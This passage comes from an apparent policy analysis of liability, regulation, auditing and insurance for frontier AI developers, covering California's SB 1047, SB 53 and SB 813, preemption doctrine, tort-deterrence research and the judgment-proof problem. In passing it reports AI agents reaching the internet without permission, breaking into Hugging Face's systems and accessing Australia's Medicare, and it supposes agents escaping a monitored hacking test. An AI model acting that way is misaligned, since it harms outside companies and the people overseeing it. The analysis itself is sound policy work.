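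The clearest example is California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, hire auditors and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, asking for much less enforcement before any harm had occurred and for the bill to focus instead on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused. Anthropic got much of what it wanted the next month, when legislators largely limited the penalties that the state's attorney general could seek to cases of actual harm or an imminent threat. Wiener said the amendments addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry.

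Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September for a different reason. He objected in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller models that might be just as dangerous.

A year later Newsom signed Wiener's next attempt, Senate Bill 53, which became the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes the move away from liability as deliberate, quoting Wiener's explanation that the earlier bill was "more of a liability-focused bill", while SB 53 was "more focused on transparency". The new law caps penalties at $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The cap applies to penalties the state collects, not to damages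 an injured person could win in a tort case.

An earlier version of SB 53 would also have required large developers to hire independent auditors every year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists several other Californian bills that included audit requirements, none of which had become law by July 2026. Business groups opposing one bill complained that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession, with no common procedures or rules of conduct. The committee's staff inferred from this that the main obstacle was the lack of a system for deciding who could conduct audits and how. Neither the business groups' letter nor the staff's explanation relied on the availability of lawsuits.

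New York and Illinois have passed similar bills. Frazier described a version of New York's RAISE Act with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to reduce the fines to $1 million and $3 million. She said the law built on California's and gave the leading technology states a common standard while the federal government lagged behind. The act takes effect in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

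The Illinois legislature went further in May 2026. Its Senate Bill 315 would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework and hire independent auditors every year. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, and Governor JB Pritzker signalled that he would sign it. Anthropic's position had changed considerably since its letter about SB 1047. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the committee's analysis, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for compulsory testing and the power to block dangerous models, saying the risks were now "clearly here".

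The evidence for political displacement is limited. The prospect of liability helped to narrow SB 1047, but it did not stop three state legislatures from later passing preventive laws, and the officials who signed or vetoed the bills gave other reasons for their decisions. However, tort law applied to AI companies the whole time, so nobody can tell whether legislators would have acted sooner or more strictly without it. The evidence that regulation displaced liability in Europe is also inconclusive. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, after the EU had adopted preventive rules in the AI Act, but it said it did so because it saw no prospect of an agreement.

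### How regulation can remove liability

Regulation can displace liability more directly, because a legislature can bar lawsuits against companies that follow its rules. In 1995, Michigan protected manufacturers from product liability claims over drugs that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved, unless the company had misled or bribed officials. The state repealed this protection in 2023.

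California considered a similar approach for AI in Senator Jerry McNerney's Senate Bill 813, which Fathom sponsored. The version analyzed in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) in April 2025 gave civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model. By the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) in May, the immunity had become a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. The following January, the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) listed neither among the bill's provisions. Opponents at that stage included both the California Chamber of Commerce and the Consumer Attorneys of California, and the trade association TechNet complained that the scheme lacked "clear incentives".

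Newsom signed the final bill on September 9, 2026. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) contains no safe harbour and does not require any developer to be audited. By January 2028 a state agency must set criteria for designating independent verification organisations to assess the risks of AI systems. Newsom signed Assembly Bill 1405 on the same day. The legislative digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a register of AI auditors that the state must set up by January 2029, but no protection from liability for the developers they audit. California kept the idea of certification but dropped the protection from lawsuits that was supposed to attract developers to it.

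Federal law can remove liability even when a statute contains no safe harbour. Under the American constitution, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, including the tort law behind most injury claims. Lawyers call this preemption. Two Supreme Court cases show how much preemption depends on the federal rule's purpose.

In *Geier v. American Honda Motor Co.* (2000), a driver seriously injured in a crash argued that Honda should have fitted her 1987 car with an airbag. Federal officials had let manufacturers choose between airbags and other devices, such as automatic seat belts, and had phased the devices in. They wanted companies to try different designs and the public to get used to them. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the lawsuit conflicted with this plan, because a state duty to install airbags would have taken away the choice. It ruled this way even though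 Congress had written that meeting a federal standard did not exempt anyone from liability under common law.

The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009). Diana Levine lost part of her arm after a clinic injected her with Wyeth's anti-nausea drug by a risky method. Wyeth argued that it could not be liable for an inadequate warning because the FDA had approved the label. The Court rejected this argument by six votes to three because federal rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen the warning without waiting for FDA approval. It treated the approved label as a minimum and allowed state law to require more.

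The table applies the same reasoning to possible federal rules on AI.

| Federal measure | Example | Likely effect on state tort claims |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard | Developers must test for certain dangers and may do more | Claims survive, as in *Wyeth* |
| Deliberate choice of methods | Developers may choose among several approved safeguards | A claim that the developer should have chosen a particular one may fail, as in *Geier* |
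| Express preemption | Congress bars state claims over approved models | Claims that fall within the ban fail |
| Voluntary agreement | Developers promise to appoint auditors | No preemption |

Ball would prefer Congress to enact his proposal, and he wants competing certifiers to try different methods. If Congress did enact it, a developer could use *Geier* to argue that a lawsuit demanding one particular safeguard interfered with this experimentation. Certification might therefore limit liability even if Congress left out the safe harbour. A clause preserving tort claims would help victims, but *Geier* shows that it might not be enough to save their claims.

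Congress has not yet gone that far. In May 2025 the House passed the moratorium Weil opposed, which would have blocked many state AI rules for ten years. It covered liability rules aimed specifically at AI but exempted general laws that treated AI like comparable technology, so an ordinary negligence claim would probably have survived. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order alone cannot cancel a state law. When California enacted SB 813 the following September, Senator Jerry McNerney's office said the state was leading because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to do so.

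Later that month Trump and six technology companies signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it cannot preempt a tort claim.

### Standards that courts can use

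The record better supports the view that regulation and liability complement each other, with preventive rules producing standards and information that courts then use. Under SB 813's final text, for example, an audit that followed a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, so neither the developer nor the claimant can win just by showing whether the developer met the standard.

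Suppose a recognised standard requires live monitoring whenever agents attempt a hacking test. If agents escape from a test and damage another company's systems, the developer can show the jury that auditors found its monitoring adequate. The injured company can reply that the developer later switched the monitoring off, or that the auditors had warned about a gap in it. Both sides have better evidence than if each developer had made up its own procedures. The standard also partly addresses Frazier's worry about judges without technical knowledge, because experts would have helped write it before the case began.

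The White House Accord could become evidence in a similar way, even though no court can enforce it. If most signatories appoint external auditors, a claimant could argue that a developer without one had departed from industry practice. But the accord would be weak evidence if the signatories did little to carry it out.

Reporting duties can also help insurers, who must estimate how often accidents happen to price liability cover. Schwarcz and Wolff explain that early cyber insurance mostly covered breaches of personal data because state laws had forced companies to report them. Insurers knew much less about other attacks, which companies could keep quiet. SB 53's incident reports could create similar records for AI, although Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers will do much to make most AI systems safer.

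Lawsuits can help regulators. In *Wyeth*, the Supreme Court observed that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that lawsuits uncover dangers the agency does not know about. Lawsuits could also uncover dangers that an AI regulator does not know about.

Audits will help courts less if the auditors depend on the companies they examine. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the July breach used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI, and a model from the same family as one that took part in the attack. A lawyer would probably raise this in court, although it does not show that METR's findings were biased. SB 813 lets a verification organisation accept market-rate payment from the developer it assesses, as long as the payment does not depend on the result.

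AB 1405 bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a developer while auditing it. An earlier version would have barred them from accepting such a job for a year afterwards. Without the one-year ban, an auditor who hopes to join a developer can still have a reason to please it, so a court may need to check where the auditors went to work next before giving their report much weight.

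## Does the threat of blame produce care or silence?

An auditor or a court can examine a developer's test results only if the developer ran the tests and kept the results. Supporters of liability expect the threat of damages to make companies more careful, which should include looking for dangers. Critics fear that a company will find it cheaper to avoid producing evidence against itself. Researchers have little direct evidence about frontier AI developers, so most of what they know comes from studies of doctors, drivers and company directors.

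### Hospitals after damage caps

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped the damages that injured patients could win for non-economic harm, such as pain and suffering. Caps reduce what doctors and hospitals pay for mistakes, so if liability makes them careful, mistakes should become more common afterwards. Zabinski and Black (2022), in *The deterrent effect of tort law*, found that preventable injuries in hospitals increased after states adopted caps.

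They compared the change in states that adopted caps with the change in other states over the same period, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose, with invented figures, that injuries rose from 10 to 13 per 1,000 patients in states with a new cap and from 10 to 12 in the others. Two of the three extra injuries would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect of the cap is one extra injury per 1,000 patients. An early draft, which Nora Freeman Engstrom reviewed for Jotwell in 2015, compared the five states with 26 others and found 10% to 15% more avoidable injuries of many kinds, but no noticeable rise in deaths.

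Some of these injuries seldom lead to lawsuits. *New Studies Show* (2014), from the Center for Justice & Democracy, quotes passages that mention both bloodstream infections from catheters and objects left inside patients after surgery. Patients are much more likely to sue over a left-behind object than over an infection. Zabinski and Black concluded that liability had encouraged hospitals to be careful in general. If AI developers respond in the same way, lawsuits over known dangers could also reduce dangers that nobody has sued over yet.

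Engstrom found the result surprising because doctors bear so little of the cost of their mistakes. Only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six claims with merit brings no payment. When claims are paid, insurers cover most of the amount and rarely charge careless doctors higher premiums. A developer that pays its own damages might respond more strongly. But Zabinski and Black acknowledge that some other change in the five states may explain the result.

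Their measure of injuries also came from hospital billing records. If a cap made staff less afraid to record mistakes, recorded injuries could rise without care getting worse, which would be evidence that liability produces silence.

### Studies that find little or no effect

Most malpractice research is less encouraging for supporters of liability. In *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no link between the risk of being sued and the quality of care. Of 20 studies of patient deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association. Results were more mixed for other measures, such as patient safety and satisfaction, where 5 of 12 studies found an association in at least some analyses.

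*Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), an editorial published with the review, warned that the review's method may have hidden real effects. The review combined studies of legal changes, some of them subtle, with studies of insurance premiums and claim numbers. Doctors often don't know the details of the law, so a small reform might not change their behaviour even if a large one would.

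The largest possible reform is to remove liability altogether. American military bases come close to this, because doctors there are immune from malpractice suits by active-duty patients. *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) describes two studies of this immunity. The immunity reduced diagnostic procedures and spending on hospital stays, but the studies found no evidence that it affected a range of birth outcomes. This suggests that fear of lawsuits leads doctors to order tests that bring patients little benefit.

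Courtemanche and Garuccio reach a similar conclusion from more than 100 pieces of evidence on malpractice reforms. They find that caps on non-economic damages usually reduce the amount of treatment without making patients worse off. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from such caps, paid for the research, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed. The authors also warn that a study may find no effect because its estimates are too imprecise to detect one.

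The clinical standards that courts apply to doctors may affect care more than the size of damages does. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2016) found some evidence that treatment improved after states began to hold doctors to higher standards, and that it did not get noticeably worse after states capped damages. For AI, this is a reason to give courts clear safety standards to apply, in addition to considering the size of awards.

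None of these studies shows how a developer would respond to the risk of a catastrophe. Doctors treat many patients, so researchers can count their mistakes and doctors can learn from them. A developer makes a few major release decisions a year, and the worst outcome may never have happened before.

### Drivers and company directors

No-fault car insurance provides another test, because injured people claim from an insurer and the law restricts their right to sue. In *The Incentive Effects of No-Fault Automobile Insurance*, Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001) studied fatal accidents in every American state from 1968 to 1994. They tried to account for the possibility that states with unusual accident rates were more likely to adopt no-fault laws. A working paper with the same title covered 1982 to 1994 and found significantly higher rates of fatal accidents under no-fault.

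Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws in Traffic Fatalities*, estimate that traffic deaths increase by about 6% under no-fault insurance. Other findings are mixed. According to van Rooij and Brownlee (2021), in *Does Tort Deter?*, six studies found between 2% and 15% more fatal accidents under no-fault and five found no effect.

If liability does make drivers more careful, it does so even though reckless driving already puts their own lives at risk. An AI developer's staff are much less likely to be hurt by their own model, so liability could add more to their reasons for care. But drivers who cause crashes are usually easy to find, while people injured by AI may never learn which model was involved.

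The clearest evidence of deterrence concerns company directors, who can buy insurance against lawsuits by shareholders. Van Rooij and Brownlee report that directors with this insurance tend to take more risks. Their companies are more likely to overpay for other firms and to have to correct their published earnings. One study of 72 companies that went public in the 1990s found that those with more insurance did worse over the next three years.

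Like the people who run AI companies, these directors have lawyers and make large decisions for a business, so they are a closer comparison than doctors or drivers. But they were risking their shareholders' money, and shareholders watch a company more closely than strangers can. The insurance may not explain all of the extra risk, because directors who plan something risky have more reason to buy insurance.

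Studies of lawsuits over defective products and pollution would be more relevant, because in those cases companies injure outsiders. Van Rooij and Brownlee could find only a 1992 review that covered such lawsuits, with two studies of products and four of environmental damage, and the results were unclear for both. Almost all of the research also examines the effects of reducing liability. Making AI developers strictly liable would increase it, which might not have the opposite effects.

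The chance of having to pay may matter more than the amount. Research on crime suggests that punishment starts to deter only when the chance of receiving it reaches 25% to 40%, depending on the crime. In a laboratory game described by van Rooij and Brownlee, students who could claim ordinary damages from each other still cooperated less over time. Cooperation improved only if claims were likely enough to succeed or if damages were three times the harm. Liability may therefore deter a developer much less if it can make its involvement hard to prove.

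### How liability can reward ignorance

In "Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products" (1997), the American law professor Wendy Wagner explained how liability can discourage manufacturers from testing their products for safety. To win a lawsuit, a worker who develops cancer after working with a chemical must prove that the chemical can cause cancer. The manufacturer is in the best position to find out, but long-term safety studies are expensive, and a bad result gives sick workers the evidence they need to sue. If the manufacturer doesn't run the study, it saves money and most of the workers lose their cases.

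Ramakrishnan applies Wagner's argument to AI. A developer's test results can show that its model was capable of causing a particular injury. They can also show that the developer knew about the danger, which may expose it to punitive damages. A careful developer can use its testing records to defend itself, but the claimant's lawyers can use them to work out where to look.

Suppose a developer's staff suspect that a model sometimes helps users write malware. A proper investigation might show that it does so in 5% of attempts. If the developer then releases the model with imperfect safeguards and someone uses it in an attack, the jury will hear about the 5% figure early in the trial. A developer that never investigated can say it had no reason to expect the attack. A jury might find that it should have tested, but the claimant would have to show that a reasonable test would have found the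 problem.

Car and chemical manufacturers have similar incentives, but government agencies can require them to report hazards and, in some cases, to test for them. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse for frontier AI because developers face much less regulatory pressure of this kind and hold most of the expertise. Outsiders could discover on their own that a chemical causes cancer, though it might take decades, but they would find it much harder to study an unreleased model that exists only on its developer's servers.

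Judges can reduce the reward for ignorance by asking for less proof of causation. Ramakrishnan points to *Zuchowicz*, in which Judge Guido Calabresi held that if a defendant's carelessness increased the chance of a particular kind of accident, and that kind of accident then happened, a jury could conclude that the carelessness had caused it. A developer that carelessly skipped tests for malware could therefore lose even though nobody can say exactly what the tests would have found. This rule does not help a victim who cannot show which company's model the attacker used.

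### Open release and a logged interface

How a developer releases a model affects how much evidence of misuse will exist. The developer can publish the model for anyone to copy, or keep it on its own servers and let customers use it through an interface that records their requests. Publishing makes misuse harder to prevent and to trace. Ramakrishnan argues that the need to prove causation can therefore push a developer towards publishing, the more dangerous option.

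The figures here are invented to illustrate his example, which has none. The last row assumes a court would consider it careless to publish this model but reasonable to offer it through the interface.

| | Published model | Logged interface |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm from misuse | $30 million | $10 million |
| Share of harm that victims can trace to the model | 10% | 80% |
| Expected damages under strict liability | $3 million | $8 million |
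| Expected damages under negligence | $3 million | $0 |

Publishing the model does $20 million more harm than offering it through an interface, but under strict liability the developer pays $5 million less in damages if it publishes. Under negligence, the developer saves $3 million by choosing the interface. Strict liability would give the developer a financial reason to choose the interface only if victims could trace more than about 27% of the harm done with the published model.

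The advantage of a negligence rule depends on how the court judges each release. If it considered both releases careless, the developer would owe the same amounts as under strict liability and would again prefer to publish. If it thought the benefits of publishing justified the risk, the developer would owe nothing for either release. A court applying strict liability could multiply damages by ten when victims can trace only a tenth of the harm, but it would need to know how much harm was untraced.

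Strict liability does reduce a different reason for silence. Under negligence, an internal report that warns of a danger can help prove that the developer was careless, and so determine whether the victim is compensated. Under strict liability, the victim is compensated without the report, so writing it adds less to what the developer may have to pay. The report could still lead to punitive damages or persuade a jury to award more for pain and suffering. Legislators could abolish those awards, but Ramakrishnan thinks the loss would be too great, because compensation alone often gives companies too little reason to be careful.

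Developers also have reasons other than lawsuits to keep records. Logs help them fix faults and stop customers from misusing the model, and can sometimes prove that somebody else's model was responsible for harm. Liability is most likely to discourage work with little commercial value, such as looking for rare dangers in a model that already sells well.

### Reporting without punishment

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mistake about six weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a scheme for reporting dangerous events. Pilots were reluctant to describe their mistakes to the agency that could punish them, so NASA has run the scheme since 1976.

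When a pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller sends NASA an account of what went wrong, NASA removes names and other identifying details before adding it to a public database. The FAA may not use the report to punish the person who sent it. If the FAA learns about the mistake in another way, it can still record a violation, but it will normally waive the fine or suspension if the person reported the event within ten days and has no recorded violation from the past five years.

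The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports about those to the authorities with the names attached. People who break a rule deliberately can still lose their licence. The scheme protects people only from FAA penalties, so an injured passenger can sue as usual.

A similar scheme for AI could have helped in late May 2026, when OpenAI staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission. An employee could have reported this in confidence, and other developers could have checked their own test environments. The July break-in at Hugging Face would probably have counted as an accident, so the scheme would not have protected OpenAI from its consequences. It also would not have protected managers who knew about a serious danger and deliberately ignored it.

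The comparison with aviation is weaker for companies than for their employees. A pilot who reports a mistake mainly wants to keep her licence, and the FAA can promise that she will. An AI company worries more about damages, which the FAA's scheme does not reduce. A 2005 federal law gives American hospitals some protection from damages by generally keeping the reports they prepare for patient safety organisations out of lawsuits, but a patient can still use her own medical records as evidence.

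A legislature could do the same for AI by protecting a developer's analysis of an incident but not the logs that show what happened. Victims would still lose evidence, and a frank internal analysis may be the best evidence of what the developer should have done. Protecting the analysis makes more sense for near misses, where nobody has been hurt and there may be no legal claim to weaken.

### Learning from public blame

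Investigators can also get information about what went wrong from sources other than companies. Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, argue that investigators can learn from the way the public blames AI. Scholars have usually dismissed such blame as scapegoating that distracts from the people who designed and used the system. Killoran and Park agree that an AI system cannot be morally responsible, but they think complaints about it can show which human decisions to examine.

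They divide complaints into three kinds:

- **Ignorance:** People do not understand how the system reached its result, which suggests that its designers or users explained too little.
- **Diminished control:** People feel that the system overruled them, which suggests that an institution gave it too much authority.
- **Condemnation:** People think the result was morally unacceptable, which suggests that those responsible for the system violated a shared standard.

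The main example is a lawsuit filed in 2023 against the American insurer UnitedHealth. Families of patients who had died claimed that an algorithm had denied care that doctors had approved. They also claimed that UnitedHealth knew the algorithm was wrong 90% of the time but kept using it because fewer than 1% of patients would appeal. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that human reviewers made every decision. A complaint that nobody would listen to the patient's doctor is about diminished control, so an investigator would ask whether those reviewers could overrule the algorithm and how often they did.

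This is a sensible way to use complaints, but it works only when people know that AI has harmed them. Angry users may reveal a dangerous chatbot, but if AI agents break into a company's servers, no one outside the developer may know that AI was involved. Killoran and Park also do not ask whether the threat of blame discourages companies from reporting problems, so they do not answer Ramakrishnan's argument.

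### What developers disclosed in 2026

Fear of liability does not always keep developers quiet. In 2026, OpenAI published its own findings about the warnings it missed before the Hugging Face breach, which would be very strong evidence for a claimant. Anthropic also disclosed incidents of its own that year.

However, Hugging Face had already made the attack public, so OpenAI may have expected investigators to identify it anyway. If so, it had little to gain from waiting. A company can also be open about an incident and still control which evidence outsiders see, as OpenAI did when it chose the week that the outside reviewers would examine.

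OpenAI was slower to report an incident involving access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It learned of the access in August 2026 but did not tell the Australian government until September 10, a delay of at least ten days and possibly almost six weeks. Fear of liability might explain the delay, but a company might also need that time to work out what had happened, and the dates alone cannot show which it was.

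Published incidents are also a poor guide to how often companies stay silent, because outsiders know only about the cases that developers disclosed or victims discovered. They cannot count the tests that a developer decided not to run. The 2026 disclosures show that developers sometimes volunteer damaging information, but liability may still affect what they look for.

### Making silence more expensive

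Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make a developer pay extra damages if it injures someone and fails to discover and disclose the incident. A milder version would excuse a developer that had taken reasonable steps to do so. The extra damages might have to be large to make disclosure worthwhile. Suppose a developer finds that its agents have done $20 million of damage to a company that has not noticed. If it tells the company, it has a 90% chance of having to pay, for an expected cost of $18 million. If it says nothing, there is a 10% chance that the company will find out and win, for an expected cost of $2 million.

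Silence would remain cheaper until the extra damages reached $160 million, eight times the compensation. If the chance of discovery were only 5%, the threshold would be $340 million, or 17 times. American courts might strike down a punitive award of that size. Ramakrishnan would also allow the extra money to go to the government, and a legislature could try to avoid the limit on punitive awards by making the payment a separate penalty.

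He also suggests extra damages for developers that did not have competent, independent experts periodically investigate the relevant risks. The rule would have to guarantee those experts access to the developer's records.

After a catastrophe, directors and officers could be personally liable if the company had not used such experts. Research gives some reason to think this would work, since directors seem to take fewer risks when they are less protected from lawsuits. For the same reason, the rule might achieve little if they could buy insurance against this liability.

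Wagner proposed that if a manufacturer had not done basic safety testing, courts presume that its product caused the plaintiff's injury unless the manufacturer proved otherwise. Under this rule, an AI developer could no longer benefit from a lack of evidence that resulted from its own failure to test. But someone would have to decide what counts as basic testing for a frontier model, and the answer might change with each new generation.

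All of these penalties also depend on a victim discovering the harm and winning in court. A legal duty to report serious incidents within a fixed time would apply even if no one sued. It would have given OpenAI a deadline for telling the Australian government about the Medicare access, whatever its reasons for waiting.

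## Harms larger than a company can pay for

A victim can discover the harm, sue and win, and still go unpaid because the developer doesn't have the money. Lawyers call such a developer judgment-proof. Steven Shavell's "The Judgment Proof Problem" (1986) analyses how this weakens deterrence, and Ramakrishnan gives figures showing how it could affect a frontier developer.

### A $5 billion company and a $200 billion catastrophe

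Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets, and its model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe that does $200 billion of damage. Ramakrishnan lets the developer choose among three safety regimes, which he calls basic, advanced and comprehensive. The two right-hand columns, calculated from his figures, show the price of each regime plus the expected loss that remains.

| Safety regime | Price | Remaining risk | Total cost to society | Total cost to a strictly liable developer |
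|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The developer does best with the basic regime, even though the comprehensive one is best for society. A catastrophe would cost the developer $5 billion however much damage it did, so a 1% chance of catastrophe costs it $50 million on average. Moving to the comprehensive regime would cost the developer another $190 million but save it only $45 million on average.

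The advanced regime becomes the cheapest option for a developer with more than $8 billion in assets, and the comprehensive regime becomes the cheapest above $37.5 billion. A company with $40 billion would therefore take the right precautions even though it could pay only a fifth of the damage. The assets a developer needs for liability to work depend on the price of the precautions as well as the size of the harm.

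### What negligence changes

Ramakrishnan argues that negligence often works better than strict liability near insolvency. A catastrophe would bankrupt a strictly liable developer however careful it had been, but under negligence one more precaution might save the company. If a court would accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, the $5 billion developer can spend $50 million on it and owe no damages, which is less than the $60 million total cost of the basic regime.

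However, the Hand formula requires more than the advanced regime, because the comprehensive regime would cost another $150 million and prevent another $800 million of expected harm. If the court insisted on the comprehensive regime, the developer would compare $200 million in safety costs with $60 million in expected liability and go back to the basic regime. The court would therefore get more safety by requiring only the advanced regime.

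Ramakrishnan's own figures don't support his claim that negligence gives this developer a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime as well as the other stricter one, depending on how well courts recognise the reductions in risk. A 1% chance of losing a $5 billion company is an expected loss of $50 million for its owners, and no rule that works only through damages can give them a reason to spend $190 million to avoid that. If courts demanded the comprehensive regime, negligence would lower the wealth at which developers adopt it from $37.5 billion to $30 billion, a fairly small improvement.

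His other example supports his argument better. A developer worth less than $1 trillion can release a model in two ways. Each carries a 1% risk of catastrophe, but the damage would be $1 trillion with one and $5 trillion with the other, and the more dangerous release earns more. Under strict liability, the developer has no reason to give up the extra profit, since either catastrophe would bankrupt it. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might persuade a jury that the developer was careful. If the developer is worth $500 billion and the safer release would definitely protect it from liability, it should be willing to give up to $5 billion in profit to choose that release.

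Ramakrishnan adds that a company's lawyers have more influence under negligence. They can tell executives that thorough testing might save the company from bankruptcy, which is not true under strict liability. But this advantage depends on juries recognising careful conduct after a catastrophe. If jurors who have seen $200 billion of damage always conclude that the developer should have done more, negligence becomes strict liability in practice and the advantage disappears.

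### Companies with little left to lose

A company in financial trouble may even have a reason to take extra risks. Suppose a developer has $5 billion in assets and owes $4.9 billion to lenders and earlier claimants. If it closed now, its owners would keep $100 million. It could instead rush out a model that is equally likely to earn $1 billion or do $3 billion of damage.

If the release goes well, the owners have $1.1 billion. If it goes badly, they lose their last $100 million, and the creditors and new victims share what is left. The release is worth $550 million to the owners on average, so they should prefer it to closing, although it leaves everyone combined $1 billion worse off.

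A negligence rule hardly helps here, because even if reasonable care were certain to clear the company of liability, it would save the owners only $100 million. Lenders can protect themselves by attaching conditions to their loans, but future accident victims can't. A compulsory test before release protects these victims regardless of the company's finances.

### Today's valuations

The largest developers are worth far more than $5 billion. OpenAI's investors valued it at $852 billion in March 2026, and *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* (Reuters, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the company wanted a much higher valuation. If the owners could lose the whole $852 billion, even strict liability would give them good reason to choose the comprehensive regime.

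The problem returns for larger catastrophes. Suppose the possible damage is $20 trillion, and a further precaution would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.05% for another $1.5 billion. The precaution would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, but a developer worth $852 billion would save only $426 million in expected liability, so it would not take the precaution.

A company's valuation is an estimate of its future profits, and a catastrophe could destroy most of them. Customers might leave, and governments might order the company to shut down its models. If a company valued at $852 billion lost 95% of its value, it would be worth about $43 billion, enough to pay for about a fifth of a $200 billion loss.

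A company's inability to pay for all the harm it causes is worse for victims than for deterrence. Owners who lose $852 billion because customers leave are as badly off as owners who lose it in court, so both prospects give them the same reason to be careful. But when all the victims are strangers, customers have less reason to leave, so liability matters more.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

An AI company's value can also disappear without a catastrophe. Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, reached a valuation of $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). It filed for bankruptcy protection in Delaware on October 12, 2026, according to a court notice reproduced in the company blog's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

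According to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*, Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy not only on legal expenses but also on the price of computing power and AI talent, and it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month. Mint's *AI startup with 12 million users faces bankruptcy* reports that the company estimated both its assets and its liabilities at between $50 million and $100 million.

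At the start of December, Character.AI announced two sales. A new company would buy its app and business for $24.7 million in cash, and Disney would pay $20 million to license its technology, according to CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash*. The combined cash is less than 5% of the company's 2023 valuation. Neither sale was final. State attorneys general who opposed the sales asked to delay the approval hearing by a week, Geoghegan (2026) reports in *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing*.

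Much of the company's value had already left with its employees. The Swedish outlet Realtid's *Disney tog 66 av 86 anställda* reports that 66 of the 86 staff had moved to Disney, which expected to pay them $180 million over three years. The company's creditors get none of that money, which is nine times the price of the licence. Dick (2026), in *Character.AI Ch. 11 Tests New Model For Preserving AI Value*, observes that an AI company's value can depend on unfinished technology and the people who know how to develop it. A court can't sell those people to pay claimants the way it could sell a factory.

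Character.AI also asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of existing claims. A buyer would then owe nothing for past injuries, and injured users would have to share the sale proceeds with other creditors. The judge did not approve the releases from liability that Disney and the former employees had negotiated, but the court could consider them later.

The case shows how little of an AI company's valuation may be left for claimants. It is weaker evidence about the largest developers, which have much more money, and about deterrence, because Character.AI might have failed even without the lawsuits. Families also had a richer defendant in Google, which joined the settlements announced in January, but people harmed by an independent developer might have nobody else to sue.

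### What insurance would have to do

Compulsory insurance could in principle solve the judgment-proof problem. Suppose Ramakrishnan's developer had to insure against the full $200 billion. Before the insurer's costs and profit, the premium would be $2 billion with the basic regime, $1 billion with the advanced one and $200 million with the comprehensive one. The developer's total costs would then equal society's, so it would choose the comprehensive regime.

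For this to work, insurers need enough money to pay the claim and a way to check which regime the developer actually uses. They currently lack the money. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. That would pay for 0.15% of the damage in the example. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their parent company. A captive sets money aside, but it brings in outside money only if another insurer agrees to share the risk.

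Insurers are also cautious because they might have to pay many claims at once. Suppose an insurer sells 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a $1 million claim each year. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year and will hardly ever see more than 25. But if all 1,000 customers use the same AI model and one defect causes every claim, the insurer may pay nothing for decades and then owe $1 billion in one year. The average loss is the same in both cases, but the second requires far larger reserves.

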